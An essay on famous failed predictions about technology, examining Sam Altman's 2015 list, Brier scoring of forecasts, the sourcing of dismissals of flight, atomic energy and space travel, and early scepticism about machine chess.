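# Failed predictions about technology and what they teach about confident expert forecasts

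## The 2015 list of failed predictions and how a forecast is judged

Failed predictions about technology are public statements about what an invention will or will not do that events later contradicted. Many are confident claims that a technology is impossible, worthless or too far off to matter. Others are promises of something that did not arrive. People have shared collections of these statements as humour for decades. They also use them to argue that if eminent physicists and surgeons were wrong about flight and anaesthesia, nobody should be much impressed when an expert says that something new cannot happen.

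In 2015 Sam Altman applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Technology predictions*, a short post on his personal blog. At the time he ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and he co-founded OpenAI later that year. The post consists of eleven quotations and almost no commentary. In one introductory sentence, Altman warns that some of the quotations are "probably apocryphal" and adds that predicting the limits of technology is really hard. The eleventh quotation is that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous". Altman used the term for a machine that outperforms people across intellectual work, roughly what other writers call superintelligence.

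Altman copied most of the entries from an older web list by the physicist Donald Simanek, whose site, *Donald Simanek's Pages*, mixes physics teaching with hoaxes and science jokes. Such lists had already circulated for years. In the email *Famous (mis)predictions*, Bennett (1995) sent a humour list at MIT a collection that several other people had already forwarded, with a note that readers had probably seen some of it before. Compilers tend to copy from one another. *Bad Tech Predictions*, a handout on the University of Notre Dame's website, cites other people's "worst predictions" articles as its sources. One of those articles is by the journalist David Pogue, whom the handout also lists for saying in 2006 that Apple would probably never make a phone.

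### What is on the list

Eight of Altman's eleven entries are dismissals that had supposedly failed by 2015. Six concern flight, the atom or space travel. The other two, on X-rays and surgery, look rather different when compared with the original documents.

The X-ray entry in Altman's list says that the physicist Lord Kelvin called X-rays a hoax in about 1900. Wilhelm Röntgen had announced his discovery of the rays at the end of 1895. According to *Perspectives*, an article on the Nobel Prize website, he posted 90 reprints of his paper on New Year's Day 1896, and Kelvin was one of a dozen recipients who also got photographs. Kelvin wrote back on 17 January, explaining that he had seen only the photographs when he sent his earlier thanks, and that on reading the paper he was "very much astonished and delighted". He may have doubted the discovery for a few days in early January, but the letter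 makes it very unlikely that he thought X-rays were a hoax four years later. Another collection, Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007), dates the remark to 1883, 12 years before Röntgen announced his discovery.

The entry on surgery is more accurate, though someone has made the quotation stronger. In Altman's version, the French surgeon Alfred Velpeau declares in 1839 that abolishing pain in surgery is a chimera and that knife and pain must "forever" go together. In *Nouveaux éléments de médecine opératoire*, Velpeau wrote that surgeons could no longer pursue this chimera "aujourd'hui" (today), and he did not say "forever". The sentence follows a survey of the methods then available, including a strap pulled tight above the incision, pressure on the nerves of the limb, and mesmerism, whose successes Velpeau attributed to stoical or dishonest patients. He also mentioned a recent claim that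 patients who inhaled a stupefying gas could undergo the largest operations without pain, but he did not say what was wrong with it.

News of surgery under ether came from Boston in 1846, and Bause (2015), in *Carte-de-Visite of Velpeau by Reutlinger*, relates that Velpeau eventually reversed his opinion. A speaker whose remarks appear in *Memorial Celebration of the Fiftieth Anniversary of the Discovery of Anæsthesia* recalled that in 1847 Velpeau told the French Academy of Sciences how he had cut an enormous cancer from the thigh of a man who felt nothing. Velpeau was wrong about something that mattered a great deal to his patients, but he was describing the methods of 1839, and he changed his mind when a better one appeared.

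The *Popular Mechanics* entry, from 1949, is hardly a failure. In Altman's version, computers in the future may "perhaps only weigh 1.5 tons". The Centre for Computing History's *Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons* gives the fuller sentence, which compares the ENIAC, an early American computer with 18,000 vacuum tubes and a weight of 30 tons, with future machines that may have only 1,000 tubes and weigh 1.5 tons. This forecast of a twentyfold reduction in weight was right about the direction, was hedged with "may", and was bold for a magazine whose own article that March, *Brains That Click* (1949), described calculators of up to 100 tons. Readers laugh at it because they take 1.5 tons as the lightest a computer could ever get. But the "no more than" in the museum's title makes 1.5 tons an upper limit, and laptops weigh less than that.

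The tenth entry is a failed promise that bitcoin would "definitely" trade at $10,000 or more, and be in wide use, by the end of 2014. Altman presumably included it to show that enthusiasts misjudge technology too. That is fair, but the entry is an odd fit because nearly all the other failures on the list are failures of imagination.

The next line is about machine intelligence, and in 2015 nobody could know whether it was wrong. Altman placed it under ten older statements and let the reader draw the conclusion. He credits both this line and the bitcoin line to "many otherwise smart people", so nobody can look up what those people said or what reservations they had.

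Altman's own view was closer to theirs than the list suggests. In "Machine intelligence", a two-part essay on the same blog, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but also wrote that it was "probably still decades away". He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe that it would never happen or was definitely very far off. Some of the people he had in mind may well have expected it to take decades too. If so, they disagreed with him about how much certainty was justified, which is hard to judge from a one-line quotation.

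### What a dismissal claims

"It will never work" can mean at least four things, and different facts would refute each of them.

The boldest meaning is that the technology would break a law of nature. A working example would refute this, and so would showing that the law does not apply. When the law is well established and clearly does apply, such dismissals are very safe. Simanek's site, the source of most of Altman's examples of foolish scepticism, also has a "Museum of Unworkable Devices" devoted to perpetual motion machines, none of which has ever worked.

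A more modest speaker means that no known method would work. This claim is about what was known in a particular year, so only a method available that year can refute it. A later invention makes the claim useless but not false. Velpeau's sentence is of this kind, and the mistake is to add "forever", whether the speaker does it or a compiler does it a century later. A survey of failed methods is much better evidence that those methods fail than that nobody will find another.

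Some people who dismiss a technology accept that it can exist but predict that nobody will want it. *Bad Tech Predictions* quotes Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, saying in 2007 that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting any significant market share. Sales figures can refute such a claim, provided that everyone agrees on what "significant" means. Altman's list has no clear example of this kind of dismissal.

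Finally, a speaker may say only that the technology will not come by a given date. One entry is Wilbur Wright's recollection that he told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. Such a claim is false if the technology arrives early and true if the date passes without it. This is an advantage over an undated "never", which can enter the record only as a failure because a single success can refute it but no amount of waiting can confirm it.

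The people who found superhuman machine intelligence ridiculous could have meant any of these. If they meant that a law of nature rules it out, they needed to explain why no machine could do what neurons do. Altman wrote that he saw no reason to think the missing pieces lay outside the scope of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If they meant that the methods of 2015 would not get there, a success in 2030 would not refute them. If they meant that it would not happen by a certain date, they needed to name the date.

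### Scoring a forecast

Judging a forecast fairly requires a rule, agreed in advance, for what will count as right. Settling the forecast by that rule is called resolution. The bitcoin prediction comes closest to having such a rule because it gives a price and a date, but a referee would still have to decide which exchange's price counts and how many users make "wide use". Predictions about machine intelligence are harder to judge. Altman complained of a bad habit of changing the definition whenever a program gets really good at something, and he gave chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and self-driving cars as examples. When a forecast has no written rule, a sceptic can keep changing the definition to avoid being proved wrong, or an enthusiast can change it to declare victory too early.

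A forecaster who states a probability is harder to catch out, because no single outcome shows that "10%" was wrong. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(p − y)²

Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a perfectly wrong one, so lower is better. Researchers now apply the same formula to forecasts by language models, as in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026).

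Suppose two people estimate the chance that each of five technologies, A to E, will reach the market within ten years. One dismisses them all. The other doubts them too, but some more than others. Ten years later, only E has reached the market.

| Technology | Arrived? | Dismisser said | Dismisser's score | Doubter said | Doubter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 2% | 0.0004 | 10% | 0.01 |
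| B | No | 2% | 0.0004 | 20% | 0.04 |
| C | No | 2% | 0.0004 | 10% | 0.01 |
| D | No | 2% | 0.0004 | 30% | 0.09 |
| E | Yes | 2% | 0.9604 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.192 | | 0.102 |

The dismisser called four out of five correctly, and with much more conviction than the doubter, but has the worse score. Almost all of the dismisser's penalty comes from E. Confident dismissal scores very well until one of the dismissed things happens. If E had failed as well, the dismisser would have won easily, with 0.0004 against 0.062.

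Whether 0.192 is a bad score depends on the baseline, a simple rule to compare the forecaster against. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is worse than the dismisser's score. But someone who knew only that about one such technology in five arrives, and said 20% each time, would score 0.16 and beat the dismisser without knowing anything about the five technologies themselves. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calls this person the lazy forecaster to beat. He also warns that there is no fair way to compare scores across different sets of events. If only one event in ten happens, the lazy forecaster scores 0.09, so a low score on a list of unlikely events may reflect the list more than the person.

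Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Checking it means grouping forecasts of similar probability and counting how many of the events came true. In MacKay's example, about 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster put at between 20% and 40% should happen. Overconfidence means stating probabilities nearer to 0% or 100% than the record justifies. The dismisser, who gave five events a 2% chance each and saw one of them happen, looks overconfident, but five events are a very small sample. Even if 2% had been the true chance each time, at least one of the five would happen about one time in ten. Ten surprises in fifty would be much stronger evidence of overconfidence, since luck would produce that many less than once in a million tries.

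Good calibration is also not enough. The lazy forecaster in the example was perfectly calibrated, because they said 20% and exactly one in five technologies arrived. The doubter did better by giving the highest probability to the one that arrived.

The Brier score has one more property that matters for people who like strong words. If a forecaster believes that the chance is p but announces q, the score that the forecaster should expect is

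p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is a penalty for stating a probability other than the one they believe, and it disappears only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Another proper score, the log score, takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is far harsher at the extremes, and if an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of zero, the loss is infinite. Taken literally, "never" is a probability of zero. MacKay cites Cromwell's rule, a statisticians' maxim that forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 should be avoided.

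None of the eleven entries on Altman's list includes a probability. One could read "never" as 0% and "definitely" as 100%, and each failure would then score 1, the worst possible. But compilers chose these statements because they failed, and the list doesn't include what else the same people predicted or how often other experts were right to dismiss something. Altman's argument requires that information because it depends on whether, and how much, a record of failed dismissals gives reason to distrust the next one.

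## Famous dismissals of flight, nuclear power and space travel

Altman's list quotes the dismissals of flight, nuclear power and space travel in one line each, which shows only that somebody was wrong. The original articles, letters and speeches often include the reasoning, which is usually good enough for a reader to find the particular step that failed.

### Flight

Altman left out the most carefully argued dismissal of flight, by Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and mathematician who was among the best-known American scientists of his time. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), published in McClure's Magazine, Newcomb compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. Weight depends on volume, so the larger machine weighs 2³ = 8 times as much. Its wing area is only 2² = 4 times as large, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load.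 Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would be the first to succeed. He expected that a watchmaker would build it and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

That last forecast was already out of date, because in May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing more than 10 kilograms for about a kilometre over the Potomac.

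The law about squares and cubes is correct, and engineers still use it. But it does not imply that large machines cannot fly. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and tilt. In level flight, lift equals weight. If a designer doubles every dimension, each square metre of wing must carry twice the load, and it can do so if v² doubles. The larger machine has to fly about 1.41 times as fast.

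| Size | Weight | Wing area | Load per unit of wing | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 512 | 64 | 8 | 2.83 |

A machine eight times as large as a working model needs a little under three times the speed. Its engine power per kilogram must increase by the same factor, because the power needed to keep a given weight in the air rises in proportion to speed. This is difficult but far from impossible, and birds manage it too. Scientific American's nineteenth-century article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* reports the finding of a M. de Lucy of Paris that heavier flying animals have less wing for their weight.

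Newcomb knew that speed produces lift. After a trial of Langley's full-size machine failed in October 1903, he wrote another essay on flight, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He estimated that a flat plate ten feet square would need a speed of no more than "a few hundred feet a second" to carry a man. He then asked how anyone could land at such a speed, since a machine that stops "falls a dead mass". But the machine that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in December 1903 needed only about 45 feet per second. It had 510 square feet of wing, and its long, narrow, curved wings gave much more lift than a flat square plate. An aeroplane can also glide when its engine stops. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before his death in 1896.

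Newcomb also saw the strength of materials as an obstacle. In 1901 he wrote that there might be hope if someone found a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Such a sheet would weigh about 3.1 tonnes in steel and 1.1 in aluminium, so a metal that nearly met the weight limit already existed. The aluminium sheet would not have been stiff enough, but a wing does not have to be a solid sheet. The Wrights' machine, which weighed about 340 kilograms with Orville aboard, had wings of cloth stretched over wooden ribs, braced one above the other with struts and wires.

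The inventor Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a design made of many small machines joined together would get round the law. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true" and that his law applied only to machines built on the same model. He then joked about harnessing hummingbirds and asked how anyone would combine their forces. A biplane is a modest version of Bell's idea, since it adds wing area without making each wing larger. Newcomb's calculation for engines had the same limit, because it assumed that a builder would simply enlarge a steam engine. Petrol engines were a different design, and the one in Langley's failed machine weighed roughly 200 pounds and produced about 52 horsepower.

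In the second essay, Newcomb claimed that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances, and he thought the demonstration was as complete as any in physics. The Wrights flew on 17 December 1903, about eight weeks after The Independent, a New York weekly, first printed the essay. Their best flight that day covered 852 feet, which was arguably not a long distance, but Wilbur flew 24 miles in October 1905. Newcomb had limited his claim to known means, as Velpeau had, and he allowed that some great discovery might change matters. But his claim was false even with that limit, because the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine.

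Newcomb also argued from history that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover some means those predecessors had not conceived of. He compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had tried for centuries before proving it impossible. The comparison assumes that flight is impossible too, which Newcomb had not shown. His calculation covered only one way of enlarging one machine, while the mathematicians' proof applied to every possible construction with ruler and compass.

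Lord Kelvin is often quoted as saying that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". *Future imperfect*, a typical list of failed predictions by William Reville in The Irish Times, combines this with dismissals of radio and X-rays in a single statement dated 1899. Kelvin's documented words come from a letter of December 1896. According to the University of Houston, he was replying to Baden Baden-Powell, who was trying to revive the Aeronautical Society. In the letter, as Quotewise reproduces it, Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning and expected no good results from the trials then under way. He was badly wrong about flight, but he was reporting his own lack of faith and didn't invoke any law of physics.

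Wilbur Wright is a more interesting case because he knew more about the problem than almost anyone. The source for his "fifty years" prediction is a speech he gave in France in November 1908, when he was already famous, recalling a private remark from 1901. People describing their own success have some reason to exaggerate their earlier discouragement, but his was real. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wing shapes, and found that they had mistaken a data error for a natural obstacle to flight. A standard figure for air pressure, which engineers had used for over a century, was about 50% too high.

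Wright's forecast was too long by a factor of 25. It did little harm because he kept working, and it suggests that experts are better at identifying obstacles than at predicting how long they will last. After one disappointing season with his gliders, he despaired of seeing flight in his lifetime, but a winter of measurements changed his mind. According to Altman's list, Wright concluded that he should avoid "all predictions". A forecaster could also have drawn the milder lesson that a date 50 years away needs a wide margin of error on both sides.

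### Nuclear energy

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made his "moonshine" remark on 11 September 1933 at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as dismissing anyone who claimed that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Early reports left out this qualification. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report printed in New Zealand two days later, said that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the journal Nature's account of the meeting, called them "the merest moonshine". The version on Altman's list also omits the qualification.

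Rutherford was talking about the method that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used in his laboratory in 1932. They fired protons at lithium, and each nucleus they hit split into two helium nuclei, releasing about 17 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. At the Leicester meeting the two men described an apparatus that gave each proton 0.7 MeV. Each successful hit therefore released about 25 times the energy of the proton that caused it, which explains why newspapers had announced the end of manual labour.

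Badash and colleagues explain that the method loses energy because only a tiny fraction of the protons hit a nucleus. The nucleus is very small and repels protons, since both have a positive charge, and most protons first lose their energy to the target's electrons. To break even, one proton in 25 would have to cause a reaction. If, for illustration, only one in 100 million did, the experimenter would use 70 million MeV to obtain 17, or about one four-millionth of the energy put in. A better accelerator could not make up a loss that large. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physicist's blog post, calls the remark "perfectly reasonable" in its context and likens the method to making antimatter in an accelerator and burning it as fuel.

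Rutherford also had years of loose talk about atomic energy to react to. In 1921, according to the Evening Post's *Illimitable Power*, a Professor Richardson told the British Association that controlled atomic energy would provide more power than any known source. The following year the chemist Francis Aston told the same body that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. Aston was right about the physics, and the same process powers the sun. But he had no way to make it happen, and the first method that worked was nuclear fission, which splits heavy atoms instead of fusing light ones.

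Some historians think Rutherford did not believe his own dismissal. According to Backreaction, John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw how neutrons might release the energy and talked it down to postpone a terrible weapon. Rutherford did worry about such a weapon, and in 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would release the energy until mankind had learned to live in peace. But a private letter to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, counts against Jenkin's theory. Rutherford wrote that he slept soundly, because if atomic disintegration had been feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He was wrong to infer from the planet's survival that nothing of the kind could occur. About two billion years ago, chain reactions ran for hundreds of thousands of years in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon, though nobody knew until French scientists found the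 traces in 1972.

The defence that Rutherford spoke only of present knowledge also has a limit. *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) includes a quotation, added by its editors, from a biography of Rutherford in which he says that people cannot control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent and "are not likely ever to be able to do so". That is a forecast about all future methods, and the accounting for proton beams does not support it.

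Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the Leicester speech in a newspaper. As he crossed Southampton Row in London, it occurred to him that the energy balance would change completely if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. The experimenter would need to supply energy to produce only the first neutron, because the reaction would produce the rest.

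Let k be the average number of neutrons from each reaction that go on to cause another. One starting neutron then causes, in total,

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

reactions, as long as k is below 1. In Rutherford's accounting k is zero, and each success is the end of the matter. With k at 0.9 the total is 10, and with k at 0.99 it is 100. Once k reaches 1 the series has no limit, and the reactions continue until the fuel runs low or something stops them. If k is 2, about 80 doublings are enough to split as many nuclei as there are in a kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily. Rutherford's conclusion depended on k being zero, and his experiments with protons could not show that it had to be.

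Szilard had not yet found an element that behaved this way. He first suspected beryllium, because its published mass implied that it could break apart and release a neutron, but the calculation relied on a wrong value for the mass of helium. In March 1934 he filed a patent application and wrote to Sir Hugo Hirst of the General Electric Company, a British firm, that physicists had "conclusive arguments" against new industrial sources of energy at present, but that he was not sure "whether they do not miss the point". That summer he offered the firm a narrower idea, using neutrons to make medical substitutes for radium. Its research laboratory replied that the process was neither new nor practical. Szilard reckoned that the laboratory had underestimated the yield by a factor of between ten million and ten billion. The laboratory later apologised for crediting the wrong discoverers, but did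 not change its decision.

Szilard eventually gave up too. After experiments on indium failed to show what he was looking for, he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium breaks into much lighter elements when it absorbs neutrons. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a telegram cancelling the withdrawal.

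The evidence could have come sooner. Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed* recounts that in 1934, while other physicists were treating atomic power as fantasy, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in a Rome laboratory and split it without realising. He thought he had made a heavier element. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken up, but nobody listened.

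Fermi is also the only person in these stories who gave a probability. In early 1939, when he was at Columbia University, Szilard wanted him to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction. Szilard recalled that Fermi first responded "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium would emit neutrons when it split and that a chain reaction could follow. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

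Scored on whether a chain reaction proved possible, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, which is poor. But this is a single outcome, and the ten percent comes only from Szilard, who had argued the other side and was speaking about two decades later. Fermi's response to his own doubt is more informative. He had thought of the possibility independently and raised it at a meeting in Washington, where, as he put it in Physics Today's *The Genesis of the Nuclear Energy Project*, the participants discussed nuclear power "in semi-jocular earnest". He then designed an experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and with Walter Zinn found them in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. A 10% chance of something so important easily justified an experiment at that price, though "Nuts!" taken at face value would not have.

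Within months the two men had made the opposite mistake. Their measurements inclined them to believe that uranium mixed with ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that using less water would make the uranium itself absorb too many neutrons. Szilard then turned to graphite. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the first controlled chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium, to 2 December 1942, nine years after the Leicester speech. A reactor first produced electricity in 1951. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, even Szilard thought when he heard about fission that nuclear power would be too costly.

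Albert Einstein's dismissal is less well sourced than Rutherford's. Altman and Reville both date it to 1932, and neither gives a source. Writers on Einstein more often cite a comparison he supposedly made to reporters in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University's *Einstein's Visit Created Iconic Image, Sparked Student To Become Influential Scientist* (2016) confirms that he lectured there on 28 December 1934. He reportedly told the reporters that releasing the atom's energy was like shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Time's *Einstein in English*, a report on the same visit, covers both the lecture and a press interview but doesn't mention birds. If the remark is genuine, it describes Rutherford's problem fairly, since most shots miss, and it fails for the same reason as Rutherford's dismissal. Einstein changed his mind in response to new evidence. In August 1939 he signed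 a letter, which Today in Science History reproduces in part, stating that recent work by Fermi and Szilard led him to expect that uranium might become an important source of energy "in the immediate future".

The last nuclear dismissal was the least excusable. In the spring of 1945 Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Truman published the remark in his memoirs ten years later. The test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 proved Leahy wrong within about three months. His expertise was real, but it was in explosives that release energy by rearranging electrons, and it was little help in judging a bomb that worked by splitting nuclei. By the spring of 1945 physicists had been running chain reactions for more than two years. They were still unsure whether the bomb's parts would come together fast enough,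 and the physicists at Los Alamos were better placed than Leahy to judge that.

### Space travel

Richard Woolley called space travel "utter bilge" in January 1956, when he arrived in Britain to become Astronomer Royal. Time magazine printed a fuller version of his remark that month. He doubted that anyone would ever put up enough money, and he thought astronomers would learn more about the universe by spending the same sum on good telescopes. Altman's two-line entry doesn't mention money, so it reads as a claim that rockets cannot reach space.

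Sputnik went into orbit 21 months later, and two Americans walked on the Moon in July 1969. Woolley's forecast about funding was wrong because he asked what space travel was worth to science, while the governments paying for it wanted to beat each other. His opinion about value for money is harder to refute. NASA put the cost of Apollo at about $25 billion, and many astronomers would have preferred to spend the money on telescopes. After the last Apollo crew left in December 1972, nobody landed on the Moon again for at least half a century.

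Lee de Forest, who invented an early vacuum tube, said that a multi-stage rocket would never carry a man to the Moon and back, "regardless of all future advances". The Associated Press reported the statement in February 1957, the year Altman gives; Reville misdates it to 1926. Apollo 11 proved de Forest wrong in 1969. To rule out every future advance, he needed a reason based on the laws of physics, and the quotation contains none.

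The physics was in fact favourable, and had been public since 1903, when the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation. A rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed u can change its own speed by

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass when the fuel is gone. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air, and a kerosene engine has an exhaust speed of about 3. The mass ratio must therefore be about 23, so only 4.4% of the rocket can be anything other than fuel. If tanks and engines take up 8%, a single rocket never reaches orbit, however large it is.

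Building the rocket in stages solves this. If two stages each provide half the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only 4.8, which leaves 21% of the mass when the fuel runs out. The tanks and engines, which the rocket drops, account for 8%, so 13% remains to start the next stage. After two stages the payload is 13% of 13%, or about 1.7% of the original mass. The Saturn V, which had three stages and burned hydrogen in the upper two, weighed about 3,000 tonnes at launch and sent about 45 tonnes towards the Moon.

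Those figures show why a sensible person in 1957 might have doubted that a Moon flight would happen soon. The flight required an enormous machine to carry a small cargo, and the crew might well have died. The figures also show that the obstacles were size, reliability and money, all of which a rich country could do something about. Woolley at least identified the obstacle that mattered, while De Forest concluded from a list of difficulties that the flight would never be possible.

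### Which quotations are genuine

Reville also lists Sir Harold Spencer Jones as the Astronomer Royal who called space travel "bunk" two weeks before Sputnik. Spencer Jones had retired from that post by then, and Woolley held it. Such lists often contain mistakes of this kind, and the best-known quotations are the least reliable. The table shows five of the most popular quotations and three from the cases above.

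| Quotation as usually given | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Duell, US patent commissioner, 1899: everything that can be invented has been invented | Unsupported | Duell's report for that year asks Congress to help inventors by improving the patent system. The comic magazine Punch printed almost the same line as a joke in 1899. |
| Thomas Watson of IBM, 1943: a world market for maybe five computers | Unsupported | No record from 1943 has come to light. In 1953 his son told shareholders that IBM had expected five orders for one new model and received 18. |
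| Bill Gates, 1981: 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody | Unsupported | Gates denies it, and nobody has produced an original. |
| Ken Olsen, head of the computer maker DEC, 1977: no reason for anyone to have a computer at home | Out of context | Olsen later explained that he meant a central computer running the household, with control of lights and doors. |
| Kelvin, about 1900: X-rays are a hoax | Unsupported | Kelvin's letter of January 1896 congratulates Röntgen on a "great discovery". |
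| Kelvin, 1895: heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible | Altered | His letter of 1896 expresses a lack of faith and makes no claim of impossibility. |
| Rutherford, 1933: power from the atom is moonshine | Altered | Compilers dropped the limit to present means and knowledge. |
| Newcomb, 1901 and 1903: no practicable flying machine from known means | Documented | Both essays survive in full. |

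None of the first five quotations is safe to use as evidence about experts. If the "five computers" remark originated with Watson's son, it was an ordinary sales forecast that underestimated orders for one expensive machine by a factor of nearly four. The genuine dismissals are longer and duller, and they come with conditions, so it is worth looking for the original source of any short, absolute statement that gives no argument.

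### From cases to frequencies

Documented dismissals show that experts can make a particular mistake, but it takes other kinds of study to learn how often they make it. Newcomb and Rutherford each made a sound calculation about one design, and then they, or the people who quoted them, applied it to every design. Readers can look for this mistake in a new claim that something is impossible by asking which part of the design must stay the same for the argument to work.

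Collecting such cases cannot show how often expert dismissals fail, because nobody lists the ones that held up well. Newcomb's own essays contain two of these. In 1901 he ridiculed a congressional experiment that tried to bring down rain in Texas by exploding dynamite. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* he called it futile to build a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell, because no known substance would withstand the pressure. He also predicted that a huge airship, perhaps a thousand feet long, was a better prospect than the aeroplane, since a floating craft gains from size. That was partly right for a while, as airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic more than a decade before aeroplanes began regular passenger service there.

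A list of ten authentic quotations in which experts wrongly dismissed a technology doesn't show how often such confident dismissals are wrong. Experts might have made 20 of them and been wrong half the time, or 2,000 and been wrong once in 200. A confident dismissal would be no better than a coin toss in the first case but very strong evidence in the second.

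## Dismissals of machine intelligence, from chess to the Riemann hypothesis

Sceptics about machine intelligence have often named a task, explained what mental ability it requires, and concluded that computers will fail because they lack that ability. Computers have since succeeded at several of these tasks, so anyone can now check the explanations as well as the forecasts.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the American research institute RAND, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four classes and expected digital computers to do well in only two. One of the other classes contained chess, Go, and proving theorems in "undecidable" mathematics, where no mechanical procedure can settle every question. The theory of whole numbers is undecidable in this sense. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of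 the best Go players in 2016, and in 2026 an AI and a mathematician proved the most famous conjecture about whole numbers.

### Chess

Dreyfus was replying to Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, a program that Simon had helped write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Two years before Simon's deadline, Dreyfus wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess".

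Dreyfus thought he knew why. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a long and angry reply by the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert, puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30 in chess and seven in draughts. Looking six turns ahead therefore means examining 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million, in chess and about 118,000 in draughts. No computer of the 1960s could examine that many chess sequences, so programmers wrote rules for skipping unpromising moves and judging the positions that remained.

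Dreyfus argued that a chess program's rules for judging positions would be circular. To evaluate a position, the program must know which pieces are in danger. But danger depends on whether another piece defends the threatened one, who has the initiative, and whether a forced checkmate is coming, and a programmer cannot define those things without referring back to which pieces are in danger. A human player starts with a vague idea of danger and makes it only as precise as the move requires. Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not do this. It would play crudely if its programmer cut the definition short, and it would never finish calculating if the programmer tried to complete it.

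Hubert Dreyfus granted that a computer could in principle play perfect chess by working through every possible game, so his objection here was practical. He was still very confident that significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion".

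In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. His loss is weak evidence of the program's strength, because he called himself a "rank amateur", as Braun (2017) mentions in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, and Greenblatt agreed that he was not much of a player. According to the chess software company ChessBase, the program also beat a player rated 1500 that year. That win is stronger evidence, since 1500 is roughly the rating of an ordinary club player.

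When a newsletter reprinted the game next to his sentence about amateur chess, Dreyfus objected that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. He was right about that sentence, and later writers have exaggerated what he said. CASTAC, a blog by anthropologists of technology, describes him as believing that a computer could not beat even a child. But his claim about the boundary was a prediction, and he based it on his argument about danger.

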